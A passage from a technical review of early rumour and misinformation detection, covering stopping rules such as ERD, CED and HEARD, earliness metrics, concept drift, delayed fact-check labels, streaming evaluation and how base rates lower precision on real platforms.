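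On Weibo, ERD decided after 7.5 hours on average and was 93.3% accurate. On PHEME, the Twitter dataset of breaking news, it took 3.4 hours and about four posts on average, and was 85.8% accurate. The first network alone, reading every post, was 95.7% accurate on Weibo and 87.3% on PHEME, so stopping early lowered accuracy by 2.4 and 1.5 points. With a fixed deadline, that network needed at least 20 hours of posts to match ERD's accuracy. ERD decided on about 80% of the conversations within six hours, and a minority of much slower decisions raised the Weibo average.

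The two accuracies measure different things because all the labelled rumours on Weibo are false, while those in PHEME may be true, false or unverified. The 85.8% on PHEME is therefore the accuracy of recognising rumours, whether or not they turned out to be false.

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a 2012 Weibo rumour that hairy crabs contained harmful hormones. About 2.3 million users helped spread it within 12 hours, and the official rebuttal came after 24 hours. ERD flagged it in 34 minutes. The most distinctive words before that point include "toxicity", "harmful" and "food safety", while "doubt" appears only in the next group of posts. ERD may therefore have relied more on the subject and tone than on users' objections. Those cues were enough to detect this rumour, but posts about a real food scare would use similar words.

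ERD's speed has also been hard to reproduce. When Zeng and Gao ran its published code on three datasets, ERD read 97.6% of the posts on PHEME and nearly all of them on the other two. They attribute this to the rewards, which penalize a wrong verdict so much more than waiting that the system learns to wait. They also grouped the PHEME posts differently from Zhou and colleagues, which may have contributed. Either way, the 3.4-hour figure applies to one set-up, not to the method in general.

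### CED: a confidence threshold

*CED* (Song, Tu and colleagues, 2018) uses a simpler rule. Its system reads reposts in groups of ten, and after each group a neural network estimates the probability p that the original post is a rumour. The system labels the post a rumour as soon as p reaches a threshold such as 0.975, and a non-rumour as soon as p falls below 1 minus that threshold. Otherwise it reads the next group.

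This has the same form as Wald's test. A probability of 0.975 corresponds to odds of 39 to 1, and the team's other threshold, 0.875, to odds of 7 to 1. In the doubt example with even starting odds, four doubting replies in a row would pass the higher threshold and two would pass the lower one. However, CED's probabilities come from a neural network, which can be very confident and wrong, so a threshold of 0.975 does not guarantee an error rate of 2.5%. Training is meant to make the threshold meaningful by encouraging confident, correct predictions after the stopping point, an early stopping point, and no return below the threshold afterwards.

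On a Weibo archive of 8,050 posts, the best version was 94.1% accurate after reading an average of 13.2% of the reposts at the lower threshold, and 94.7% accurate after 17.9% at the higher one. The higher threshold improved accuracy only slightly because accuracy was already high. On a Twitter archive of 988 items, the same version read more at the higher threshold (43.8% against 32.1%) and was slightly less accurate (70.4% against 72.1%). A test set of about 220 items is too small to distinguish those two accuracies, so the higher threshold delayed decisions on Twitter without any visible benefit.

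*News Labeling as Early as Possible* (2019) adds two conditions to the threshold. The probability of the current verdict must have risen since the previous step, and by less than a set limit. With a threshold of 0.9 and a limit of 0.03, a detector whose probability goes from 0.88 to 0.93 would wait, because its probability is still rising quickly. If the next value were 0.94, it would stop.

### HEARD: predicting when the verdict stops changing

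A detector can pass a confidence threshold and then change its verdict ten minutes later when new posts arrive. Zeng and Gao designed HEARD to estimate whether this will happen. After each group of posts, one network gives a verdict, and the system counts how often the verdict has changed. If the verdicts so far are rumour, non-rumour, rumour, rumour, the count is 2.

A second network then treats the flips as events in a Hawkes process, the kind of model that Naumzik and Feuerriegel used for retweets. Unlike theirs, it does not assume that each event's influence fades steadily. It estimates λ(t), the expected rate of flips at each future time t, and adds it up from the present moment tᵢ onwards:

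expected further flips = ∫ λ(t) dt, from tᵢ to infinity

HEARD stops reading and decides when it predicts that its verdict will not flip again. The table shows Zeng and Gao's comparison, including the share of posts each system read before deciding. The last row is a BERT model that reads only the first post.

| System | Twitter claims: accuracy (posts read) | PHEME: accuracy (posts read) | BEARD: accuracy (posts read) |
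|---|---|---|---|
| ERD | 69.6% (99.9%) | 78.4% (97.6%) | 70.9% (100%) |
| CED | 68.5% (81.1%) | 80.0% (88.4%) | 76.9% (67.4%) |
| HEARD | 71.6% (34.8%) | 82.3% (28.4%) | 78.9% (49.0%) |
| First post only | 62.3% (2.6%) | 83.9% (16.3%) | 56.5% (9.1%) |

HEARD was more accurate than ERD and CED on all three datasets and used far fewer posts. However, HEARD's designers ran this comparison, and in it CED used 81% of the posts on the Twitter claims. When CED's designers, Song and colleagues, tested it on a nearly identical archive, it used 32 to 53%. HEARD's speed advantage may therefore be smaller against well-tuned competitors.

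A stable verdict can also be wrong. Zeng and Gao acknowledge that some rumours look settled for a long time until an authoritative source refutes them, often with little engagement. Given steady support for such a rumour, HEARD would predict no further changes to its verdict and stop before the refutation.

### Stopping rules in 2025 and 2026

Running a large language model after every new post is slow and expensive. *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent* therefore uses a small network to process the posts and decide when to stop, then runs the language model once to classify them. The small network needs only 50 labelled conversations for training, and the language model needs no extra training.

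The team trained the small network to imitate examples of good timing. To create the examples, they ran the language model after every post in the training conversations and marked three kinds of stopping point. The "conservative" point is the first moment from which the verdict is correct and stays correct. The "early-action" point is the first correct verdict, even if it later flips. The "misleading" point is where the model settles on a wrong verdict, a pattern the network learns to avoid. Giving more weight to the conservative examples made decisions later and more accurate.

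With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the system reached a macro-F1 of 0.646 on PHEME after reading 20.5% of the posts. HEARD, retrained on the same 50 conversations, scored 0.501 after 26.6%. On BEARD, the dataset built for early detection, the system had no advantage. It scored 0.546 after 54.5% of the posts, while HEARD scored 0.553 after 33.7%. The system's timing also varied widely between repeated runs. On the Twitter claims, it read 52.6% of the posts on average, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points over five runs.

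The learned timing does not always transfer to new events, either. When the team trained the small network on PHEME and tested it on COVID-19 rumours, GPT-4o mini scored 0.521, below the 0.578 it scored when reading only the first post without any stopping rule.

Research on detecting early signs of depression in people's posts uses a similar approach. *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (2026) trains a small network to stop at the first round in which a classifier assigns a depressed user a probability of depression above 0.5, and adds a gate that requires sustained confidence. The depressed users wrote about 2.6 times as much text as the others at every round, so the amount of evidence at a given round depended on the class.

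### Measuring earliness

Song and colleagues introduced the early rate, which most later work on rumours has adopted. If a detector decides on item i after tᵢ groups of reposts, and the item eventually collects Fᵢ groups, then over N items

early rate = (1/N) × Σ tᵢ / Fᵢ

A lower value means an earlier decision. Song and colleagues say they cut detection time by about 86% on Weibo, but the measure counts reposts, not minutes.

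The final length Fᵢ is also unknown until the spread is over. Suppose a detector flags two posts after 50 reposts. If one stops at 100 reposts and the other reaches 10,000, their early rates are 50% and 0.5%, even though both were flagged at the same point. Successful intervention also worsens the score. If a platform limits the second post's distribution after the flag and the post stops at 55 reposts, its early rate becomes 91%.

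Researchers can calculate the early rate afterwards on an archive where nobody intervened, but a live detector cannot set its checkpoint at a share of the final length, because that length is not yet known. *Ahead of the Spread* (2026) uses such checkpoints in its test, giving its detector none, the earliest 10% or the earliest 30% of each article's interactions. For an article that ends up with 20,000 interactions, the 10% stage includes 2,000. The final length is also hard to estimate early. In *From Veracity to Diffusion* (2025), a model used the first ten tweets to predict which items would be among the 5% most widely spread. Its AUC was 0.907 for real news but 0.537, close to guessing, for fake news.

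Zeng and Gao's stabilised early accuracy is the average of three quantities: accuracy, the share of posts that come after the decision, and the share of later verdicts that do not flip. Because the measure is an average, speed can make up for errors. On BEARD, the model that read only the first post scored 0.758 and HEARD scored 0.765, although HEARD was 22 points more accurate.

Research on depression uses two other measures that could also apply to posts. The early risk detection error, or ERDE, assigns a cost to each decision and averages the costs, so lower is better. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) gives the definition. A false alarm costs c_fp, a miss costs c_fn, a correct "no" costs nothing, and a correct alarm after k posts costs c_tp multiplied by

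1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − o))

where o is a deadline in posts. With a deadline of 50, this delay penalty is 0.007 at 45 posts, 0.5 at 50 and 0.993 at 55. Ten posts thus separate an almost perfect decision from one that counts as badly as a miss, and beyond them a correct alarm earns almost nothing. The same deadline also applies to people who post very different amounts. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) suggests setting a separate deadline for each person, and a platform could similarly set one for each post according to how fast it spreads.

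The penalties can produce odd rankings. In the first shared test of depression detectors, 52 of 401 people were depressed, and the penalty was 1 for a miss and 0.129 for a false alarm. A program that never raised an alarm would have an ERDE of about 13%. One that flagged everybody at the first post would score better, at about 11%, even though it couldn't distinguish depressed people from others.

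*Measuring the latency of depression detection in social media* proposed latency-weighted F1 to address problems with ERDE. It multiplies the F1 score by a speed factor:

latency-weighted F1 = F1 × (1 − median penalty over correct alarms)

penalty(k) = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−p(k − 1)))

The penalty is 0 for a decision after one post and rises gradually towards 1. With the usual setting, p = 0.0078, it reaches one half after about 142 posts. This removes ERDE's sudden deadline, but taking the median can hide slow decisions. If a detector raises 100 correct alarms, 51 after the first post and 49 after a thousand, the median penalty is 0, so the detector gets a perfect speed score even if the 49 slow alarms concern the posts that spread most.

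### Counting views after the decision

All these measures count posts, not the people who see them. A measure based on reach would use the share of a false post's views that come after the decision. Let Vᵢ be all the views that false post i collects without any intervention, and vᵢ the views it has when the detector flags it. Then

reach after decision = Σ (Vᵢ − vᵢ) over the false posts caught / Σ Vᵢ over all false posts

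A missed post adds all its views to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. A post with a million views counts a hundred times as much as one with 10,000.

The following invented detectors both judge the same stream, which contains 100 false posts. For simplicity, every post gets 10,000 views.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| False posts caught | 90 | 70 |
| True posts wrongly flagged | 10 | 30 |
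| F1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Share of views gone before the decision | 80% | 20% |
| Reach after decision | 18% | 56% |

Detector A has a clearly higher F1, but Detector B's warnings could reach about three times as many views. A's 90 correct alerts come when each post has only 2,000 views left, so warnings could reach 180,000 of the million views. B's 70 alerts come when each post has 8,000 views left, so warnings could reach 560,000.

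The reach measure leaves out true posts, however, and B also makes its mistakes early. Its 30 wrong alerts would put a warning on 240,000 views of true posts, against 20,000 for A. B would therefore warn on 380,000 more views of false posts than A, but also on 220,000 more views of true ones. A platform should prefer B only if mislabelling one view of a true post does less than about 1.7 times the harm of leaving one view of a false post without a warning. Reporting both totals lets platforms weigh these harms explicitly.

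The measure needs view counts over time, which most archives lack. Reposts could serve as a rough substitute, though one repost by a large account can bring more views than hundreds by small ones. Like the early rate, the measure also depends on a final total that would change if the platform acted on the post, so researchers should calculate it on posts that nobody labelled or restricted. A live system can at least record vᵢ, the number of views before each decision, without knowing the final total.

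### The case for waiting

Wrongly flagging true news early can discourage people from reading or sharing information they need, such as an evacuation order. Surprising true stories are especially likely to be flagged because they attract the same doubting replies as hoaxes. In the Wald example, a true story with doubt in 30% of its replies would look exactly like a false one, and the 5% test would label it false 95% of the time. More replies of the same kind would not help, though an official statement might.

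The detector in *Clock against Chaos* (Ghosh, Mitra and Nakov, 2024) can delay its verdict. It labels a tweet false if its belief score is at least 0.80 and true if the score is below 0.30. For scores in between, it imposes a "temporal embargo", withholding judgement and checking again at intervals. F1 rose from 0.847 for the initial verdicts to 0.952 after the embargo. The figures do not show how much of this gain would have come from judging every tweet later.

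Waiting helps more on some subjects than on others. With the embargo switched off, the same system's F1 on tweets about the war in Ukraine rose from 0.620 after 30 minutes to 0.942 after 24 hours. On anti-vaccine tweets, it rose from 0.881 to 0.941. On a set of news tweets, the system misjudged 58% of entirely false tweets after 15 minutes and 15% after a day, while errors on entirely true tweets fell only from 21% to 15%. These scores measure agreement with paid online workers who rated each tweet from 1 to 5, not with professional fact-checkers.

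Ghosh and colleagues also report the share of interactions that fall within the embargo, and present it as a reduction in spread. On PHEME, a four-hour embargo covers 60% of retweets and 84% of likes. The embargo reduces spread only if the platform holds the tweet back during that time. If the platform only withholds its verdict, the percentages measure how many interactions happen before the verdict. The figures are also doubtful because they rise in exact proportion to time during the first hour, whereas Pfeffer and colleagues found that views of a tweet peak after about a minute.

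More discussion can also make a verdict worse. *Estimating predictive uncertainty for rumour verification models* (2020) describes a true rumour that a model classified correctly at its second step, with low uncertainty. As the discussion continued, the verdict changed to false and the uncertainty rose. The paper suggests accepting predictions only at the steps with the lowest uncertainty, which might have kept the correct verdict. A live system cannot compare the current step with later ones, so it would need a threshold or a forecast like HEARD's.

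Sending a post to a fact-checker needs weaker evidence than labelling it, so a platform can set a separate threshold for each action. In the eight-reply example, it could queue the post for checking when L reaches 7, at the third reply, and label it only when L reaches 99, at the eleventh. This would give the fact-checker eight more replies' time, which might be enough to settle the question before the label was due.

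## Drift, late labels and streaming tests

A stopping rule relies on rates that its designers measured in past posts, such as how often replies under a false post express doubt. If those rates change after launch, the detector keeps using the same thresholds and makes more mistakes. Retraining can help, but it needs new verdicts, which arrive late. The chronological splits discussed earlier test a fixed detector on one later period. A platform also needs to know how performance changes over months as its engineers update the detector.

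### Three ways a stream can change

Concept drift covers three different changes. Let X be the content of an item and Y its label, true or false.

New content changes which items arrive, P(X), but not the verdict a given item deserves, P(Y | X). When the Omicron variant of the coronavirus appeared in late 2021, for example, people posted false claims about it that no earlier training set could contain.

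When only the share of false items changes, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) stays the same, so hoaxes and honest posts each read as before. For example, false items might rise from 2% to 6% of political posts before an election.

When the link between content and truth changes, the same text deserves a different verdict. In February 2020, US health authorities advised healthy people against wearing masks in public, but in April they began to recommend face coverings. The sentence "health officials say healthy people don't need masks" was accurate in February and false in May.

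When the share of false items changes, the probability that a given text is false also changes, even if its wording means the same thing as before. Suppose a phrase is three times as common in false items as in true ones. If half of all items are false, an item with that phrase has a 75% probability of being false. If only 10% are false, the probability drops to 25%. A detector trained on the first mix will flag too many items as false in the second.

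In *Time-Aware Datasets are Adaptive Knowledgebases for the New Normal*, Suprem, Vaidya and colleagues (2022) argue that detectors fail because some facts go out of date. They collected tweets about COVID-19 over 25 months, trained classifiers on the first three months and tested them on each later month. Accuracy fell, almost to the level of guessing for most text-only models. Models that also used share and like counts declined more slowly.

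The experiment does not show how much of this decline came from expired facts and how much from new topics. The labels are also a problem, because Suprem and colleagues labelled most tweets with models they had trained on existing datasets of COVID misinformation. Such models can be as out of date as the classifiers under test, especially on posts where official advice had changed. Human annotators labelled a sample of about 400 tweets a month, but the team kept only those on which all five agreed.

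### Content and class mix in Fakeddit

Stepanova and Ross (2023), in *Temporal Generalizability in Multimodal Misinformation Detection*, tried to separate the effect of new content from that of a new mix of classes. They used Fakeddit, an archive of Reddit posts, and kept the roughly 660,000 posts from 2008 to 2019 that have both a title and a picture. Each post takes its label from its forum, so everything on r/usnews counts as true and everything on r/theonion as satire. Their detector uses two pretrained networks to convert the title and picture into numbers, which it feeds to a small classifier.

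They first compared a random split with a chronological split of the same size. On the chronological split, macro-F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.78 for separating true posts from false ones, and from 0.60 to 0.52 when the detector also had to distinguish five kinds of false post. In the two-class test, recall on false posts fell by 13 points and recall on true posts rose by 4, because the detector labelled more posts as true.

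They then trained a detector on posts up to May 2017 and tested it on five successive periods of about five months. They scored the detector twice on each period, once with the period's original mix of classes and once on a subsample with the same mix in every period.

| Test period | Share of posts that are false | Accuracy | Accuracy with a constant mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 to April 2018 | 76% | 82% | 60% |
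| May to September 2018 | 73% | 79% | 59% |
| September 2018 to February 2019 | 41% | 48% | 46% |
| February to July 2019 | 37% | 48% | 45% |
| July to November 2019 | 31% | 40% | 42% |

Accuracy fell by 42 points in the ordinary test and by 18 with a constant mix of true and false posts, so the changing mix accounts for more than half of the drop. The early scores are also less impressive than they look. If the constant mix was half true and half false, the first row implies that the detector caught nearly all false posts but recognised only about one true post in five, which still gives high accuracy when 76% of posts are false.

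Stepanova and Ross conclude that new content mainly lowers recall, while a new mix of true and false posts mainly lowers precision. The second effect follows from the definitions of precision and recall. A detector that catches 80% of false posts and flags 20% of true ones has a precision of 93% when 76% of posts are false, but 64% when 31% are false. Its recall is 80% in both cases.

Stepanova and Ross also suggest retraining about once a year, because performance collapsed around 450 days after the end of the training data. The evidence for that interval is weak. The period in which the collapse occurred holds only 2.5% of the archive and the next one holds 14%, so the archive's builders may have changed how they collected posts. Since labels come from forums, a change in which forums contributed would alter the topics, the style and the share of false posts together. Manipulated images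 stayed easy to detect over time, which they attribute to stable photo-editing techniques. But every manipulated image in the archive comes from a single forum, so the result may only show that one community kept its habits.

### News that AI has remade

Generative AI can quickly change the look of news without changing its meaning. *Drifting Away from Truth* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect with a benchmark called DriftBench. The benchmark started with 4,000 pairs of a photograph and a text, including 2,000 fake pairs in which the two came from different news reports. GPT-4o then paraphrased or falsified texts, and an image generator produced variants of the photographs or new pictures, which brought the total to 16,000 items. Six detectors based on models that read both text and images lost 14.8 points of F1 on average.

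This figure comes from items in which AI had regenerated the picture and left the text alone. Paraphrasing the text had minimal impact. Most of the extra errors were real news items that the detectors classified as fake. GPT-4o mini correctly classified 75.6% of the real items with their original photographs but only 35.7% with regenerated ones, while its recall on fake items rose slightly, from 91.1% to 93.1%. For one real item, about Prince Harry's return to Afghanistan, the regenerated picture showed a soldier with an Apache helicopter, and the model classified the picture and text as mismatched.

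Some of these errors are debatable, since many editors would object to a synthetic photograph beside a true report. Li and colleagues also created all the variants at once rather than following a stream over time, so their result shows how vulnerable these detectors would be if AI pictures replaced photographs, but not how fast this is happening. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

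### Test-then-train

Test-then-train evaluation, also known as prequential evaluation, uses each item first to test the detector and then to train it. Items arrive in time order. The detector classifies each item, and the test program compares the answer with the label and updates a running score. The detector then trains on the labeled item before the next one arrives.

A plain average over the whole stream reacts slowly to change, so researchers usually give recent items more weight. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) describes two ways to do this: a sliding window, which counts only the latest items, and a fading factor. With a fading factor α slightly below 1, the error rate after item t is Sₜ / Nₜ, where

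Sₜ = eₜ + α × Sₜ₋₁ and Nₜ = 1 + α × Nₜ₋₁

and eₜ is 1 if the detector misjudged item t and 0 otherwise. Suppose a detector gets 90% of 10,000 items right and then only 60% of the next 1,000. The plain average is still 87%. With α = 0.999, the score is 71%, a much clearer warning.

This procedure assumes that each label arrives immediately. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) distinguishes between labels that arrive immediately, after a delay, or never. Fact-checks are usually late or missing. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) handles late labels with a pending queue, which stores each item with the prediction the detector made when the item arrived. Once the label comes in, the test program scores the stored prediction, and the detector trains on the item.

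### A two-week delay, week by week

Suppose a detector judges posts in weekly batches and fact-checkers take two weeks to deliver their verdicts. The verdicts on week 1's posts are complete at the end of week 3, and engineers can use them to retrain the detector for week 4. Suppose the detector gets 90% of posts right on subjects it has trained on and 60% on new ones. In week 5 a new disease outbreak begins, and from then on half of all posts are about it.

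| Week | Accuracy if verdicts were immediate | Newest verdicts available at the start of the week | Actual accuracy with the delay | Latest weekly accuracy the team can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | Week 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 75% | Week 2 | 75% | 90% |
| 6 | 90% | Week 3 | 75% | 90% |
| 7 | 90% | Week 4 | 75% | 90% |
| 8 | 90% | Week 5 | 90% | 75% |

Because verdicts arrive late, the detector has three bad weeks instead of one. The drop appears on the team's dashboard only at the start of week 8, after retraining has already solved the problem. If a different story replaced the outbreak every three weeks, the detector would always be training on the previous story and would stay at 75%.

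The example also shows why the pending queue must store the original prediction. If the test program instead reran the current detector on the week 6 posts when their verdicts arrived at the end of week 8, the detector would already have trained on week 5 posts about the outbreak. It would then score 90% on posts that it had originally judged with 75% accuracy.

### Verdicts that never arrive

According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), a score based only on verified items is merely out of date if neither the detector's answers nor the true labels affect which items people verify or how long verification takes. Otherwise, the score is also biased.

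On a platform, the detector's answers often influence which posts are verified, because moderators send flagged posts to fact-checkers. Suppose a stream of 1,000 posts contains 50 false ones, and the detector flags 60 posts, 30 of them correctly. If fact-checkers see only the flagged posts, the team can calculate that precision is 50%, but it cannot calculate recall, because nobody checks the 20 false posts the detector missed. If a new kind of hoax then escaped the detector, the measured precision would not change. Retraining on these verdicts would not help, since none of them concerns the new hoax. To find such misses, fact-checkers have to examine a random sample of the posts the detector did not flag.

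### Alarms that need no labels

Conventional drift alarms sound when a detector's error rate rises. They can measure that rate only on verified items, so in the weekly example such an alarm could not sound before the end of week 7. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) likewise notes that long delays leave a system without the recent labels that many alarms depend on.

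An alarm can avoid the wait for labels by comparing the content of new items with that of older ones. One simple measure of the change is the population stability index, which banks use to monitor credit models. It adds up (q − p) × ln(q / p) over a set of categories, where p is a category's earlier share and q its current share. Suppose health posts rise from 20% to 45% of a stream, political posts fall from 50% to 30%, and all others fall from 30% to 25%. The index is 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.31. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a major change.

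Suprem and colleagues use a similar idea to decide when to start a new training window. They measure how much each day's tweets overlap with the previous day's and start a new one when the overlap falls below a threshold. *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings* (2023), a review, describes a system that trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses texts and reconstructs them, to learn what normal input looks like. Texts unlike the training data are typically harder to reconstruct, so a rise in reconstruction errors can indicate new content.

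These alarms cannot detect a change in the link between content and truth. For example, the sentence about masks contains the same words in May as in February. The alarms can also sound when a detector's performance has not dropped. News coverage changed greatly in 2020, yet the pandemic did not reduce performance in Verhoeven and colleagues' test on articles labelled by publisher.

Drift alarms are hard to evaluate because nobody knows exactly when drift began in a real stream. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) notes that researchers often use classification accuracy as a substitute, and argues for comparing alarm times with known drift times. That usually requires artificial data. As a compromise, Pfahringer (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, compares 14 alarms on seven real datasets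 after inserting controlled changes, including changed class shares and swapped labels.

### Retraining and forgetting

Engineers can retrain the detector after an alarm or on a fixed schedule. Frequent retraining reduces the time the detector spends out of date, but it can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills while learning new ones. Suprem and colleagues updated their classifiers every month in one test and every two months in another, each time using labels from the preceding period. After a few rounds, the classifiers updated monthly performed close to chance, while those updated every two months declined less. Suprem and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, but smaller batches of unreliable labels could also have contributed, so the result does not show that two months is a good interval.

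Mixing older items into each update is a common way to limit forgetting, and it helps when an old rumour returns. For misinformation, though, engineers must also check whether the old labels still hold. Keeping the February post about masks with its label "true" teaches the detector outdated advice. According to *Lifelong Evolution* (2025), small language models do well on past events with plenty of training data and worse on emerging ones, while large models with frozen parameters lack task-specific training. The paper therefore proposes a system in which large and small models learn together as new events arrive.

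### Streaming experiments on fake news

Few researchers have tested fake news detectors on a stream. In *Fake News Detection from Data Streams* (2020), Ksieniewicz, Zyblewski and colleagues used test-then-train with three kinds of classifier, and the classifiers' performance stabilised as they learned. The data came from 244 websites and covered only 25 October to 25 November 2016. In a larger study, *Incremental Learning for Fake News Detection* (2022), Silva, Pires and Almeida point out that one month is probably too short to study drift.

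Silva and colleagues trained four simple classifiers on news from 2019 and tested them on news from 2020, using about three million articles before exclusions. They labelled each article by whether its source was reliable. Performance dropped sharply when they left the classifiers unchanged, with F1 falling 39% from December 2019 to January 2020 for one classifier and 64% for another. Classifiers that kept learning started 2020 at about their 2019 level and improved during the year.

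Silva and colleagues think news about COVID-19 probably caused the drop. This is doubtful because the classifiers had already lost much of their performance in January, before the pandemic dominated the news. The collection changed at the same time, from 260 sources in 2019 to 519 in 2020, and the share of unreliable articles rose sharply. The classifiers that kept learning also used a fixed vocabulary from 2019, so they could not learn from new words such as "Covid". Their recovery therefore probably had more to do with new publishers and a new mix of classes than with the language of the pandemic.

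The experiment also compared immediate feedback, feedback on a random part of the articles, and delayed feedback. The differences were mostly small, and Silva and colleagues conclude that the type of feedback is not crucial. But the delay was only 0 to 20 articles. The 2020 collection contains nearly 1.8 million articles, or about 4,900 a day, so 20 articles arrive in around six minutes, or somewhat longer after the exclusions. The result therefore does not apply to fact-checks that take days. The team also found that training only on misclassified articles worked about as well as training on all of them. This reduces computation but hardly reduces the number of verdicts needed, because someone still has to find out which articles were misclassified.

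Recent work has moved towards larger models and newer data, but it does not usually include realistic label delays. *Employing Sentence Space Embedding for Classification of Data Stream* (2024) tests deep networks on a stream of fake news and argues that researchers have been too quick to dismiss such networks as slow. *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (2025) introduces a set of 3,487 articles from June 2024 to September 2025, on which its detector outperforms earlier ones when evidence is limited. A recent test set like this shows how a detector handles new content, but not how it would perform after months of updates with late verdicts.

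### A time-aware score from malware detection

Researchers who detect malicious software face a similar problem, because attackers keep changing their programs. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) introduced a framework for testing malware detectors over time, and a later paper also titled *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) extended it to 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. The framework has three rules. All training items must be older than all test items. In each test period, malicious and harmless items must come from the same dates. The share of malicious items in the test must match the share in real use.

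Its score, called area under time (AUT), summarises performance over N successive periods. If f(k) is the detector's score in period k, such as its F1, then

AUT = 1 / (N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

AUT is an average in which the first and last periods count half as much as the others. For the five accuracies in the Fakeddit test, it is (0.805 + 0.635 + 0.48 + 0.44) / 4 = 0.59, where each term is the mean of two consecutive accuracies. A detector that stayed at 59% throughout would get the same score, so AUT should be reported with the individual accuracies.

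Kan and colleagues found that Drebin, a well-known malware detector, had an F1 of 0.85 when they mixed apps from all dates. When they trained it on 2014 data and tested it over the next 48 months, it had an AUT of 0.50. To measure how much retraining helped, they labelled a share of each month's new apps, choosing those the detector classified with the least confidence, and added them to the training data.

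| Share of new apps labelled | Labels over 48 months | AUT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 |

Labelling 1% of the apps, about 42 a month, gave nearly half the improvement of labelling all of them. A newsroom could check about 42 claims a month, so a similar result for misinformation would be useful.

The three rules carry over well to misinformation detection. Twitter 16 breaks the second, because its rumours and non-rumours come from different periods. The third is harder to satisfy, since few platforms know what share of their posts is false. The score needs more care, because monthly test periods are too long for rumours that last days, but a single week may contain too few verified falsehoods for a reliable F1. The newest periods will also lack the verdicts that take longest, so they may contain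 mostly easy cases and their scores may be too high.

The retraining results are less likely to carry over because they assume that one month's labels are ready for the next. Kan and colleagues could take their labels from existing antivirus reports, but a new rumour has no verdict until somebody checks it. The posts a misinformation detector is least certain about may also be hard for fact-checkers to settle quickly. Drift also varies among types of malware. On malicious PDF files, a different detector had an AUT of 0.97 over ten weeks, so the decline for Android apps cannot predict the decline for posts.

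### Do language models with search still need retraining?

A language model that searches the web can read about a new event without retraining. It may also handle a changed link better than a trained classifier, because it can look up the current advice on masks. Some evidence suggests that frozen models cope with new events. Qwen3-235B led the November 2025 edition of *LiveFact* and led again on the December edition, which used new events, with an average of 71.0. The team reports that the two months' results correlate highly. However, the editions were only a month apart, and the benchmark supplied the evidence, so the models did not have to find it.

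Outdated advice also stays on the web, so a model that searches has to check the dates. Evidence can also be false. When Li and colleagues added fabricated evidence to the items with regenerated pictures, all six detectors lost accuracy, by between 3 and 27 points. The largest loss was in a system that writes its own search queries. The ability to search does not fix this problem, and retraining would not necessarily fix it either.

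Search also does not prevent precision from dropping when the share of false posts falls. A platform can respond by raising its threshold for acting on a post, but it needs recent verdicts to choose the new threshold.

Monitoring may even become harder, because a search index changes every day and a provider can replace the model behind a service, whereas an unchanged classifier is the same system that produced last month's results. In the weekly example, a model with search might have judged posts about the outbreak well from the first day, but the team would still have had to wait until the end of week 7 for the verdicts needed to check this.

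## Rare targets in a large stream

A detector's precision falls when false posts become a smaller share of the stream, as the Fakeddit example showed. The drop can be much larger when a detector moves from an archive where about half the items are false to a platform where false posts are a small minority.

### Why a balanced test misleads

The standard benchmarks are close to balanced. Weibo contains 2,313 rumours and 2,351 non-rumours. In the two-class versions that Mu and colleagues used, Twitter 15 has 372 rumours and 370 non-rumours, and Twitter 16 has 205 of each. PHEME is less even, with rumours making up 34% of its tweets. "Fake and Real News", the corpus that *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* audits, has 23,481 fake articles and 21,417 genuine ones from a single newswire. Chen, Huang and Dhingra balanced their data on purpose for *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial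 Feedback*, removing items from the larger class of PolitiFact and Snopes claims until the two classes were equal.

A balanced set gives researchers many false examples for the same labelling effort. It also doesn't distort recall or the false alarm rate, which is the share of true items that the detector wrongly flags. Precision, however, depends on both classes. Let r be the recall, f the false alarm rate and π the base rate, the share of items that are false. Among N items, πN are false, and the detector flags rπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are true, and it flags f(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the right alerts by all alerts cancels N:

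precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

Suppose a detector has 95% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. The table compares a balanced test with a day on a platform where users publish a million posts and 0.5% of them are false.

| | Balanced test | One day on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| True posts | 5,000 | 995,000 |
| Right alerts | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| Wrong alerts | 250 | 49,750 |
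| Precision | 95% | 8.7% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |

The detector catches the same number of false posts in both cases, but the platform has 199 times as many true posts and therefore 199 times as many wrong alerts, a difference that accuracy does not show.

An alert multiplies the odds that a post is false by r/f, which is 19 here. This raises the odds from 1:1 to 19:1 in the balanced test, but only from 1:199 to 19:199 on the platform.

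Reducing false alarms therefore raises platform precision much more than catching the last few false posts. Perfect recall would raise it only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise precision to 32%, and cutting it to 0.1% would raise precision to 83%. To reach the 95% precision of the balanced test, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 4,000 true posts.

Most benchmarks are too small to measure such a low rate. The Weibo test set has 463 non-rumours. If a detector flagged none of them, its real false alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.65%, and its precision on the platform would then be about 42%.

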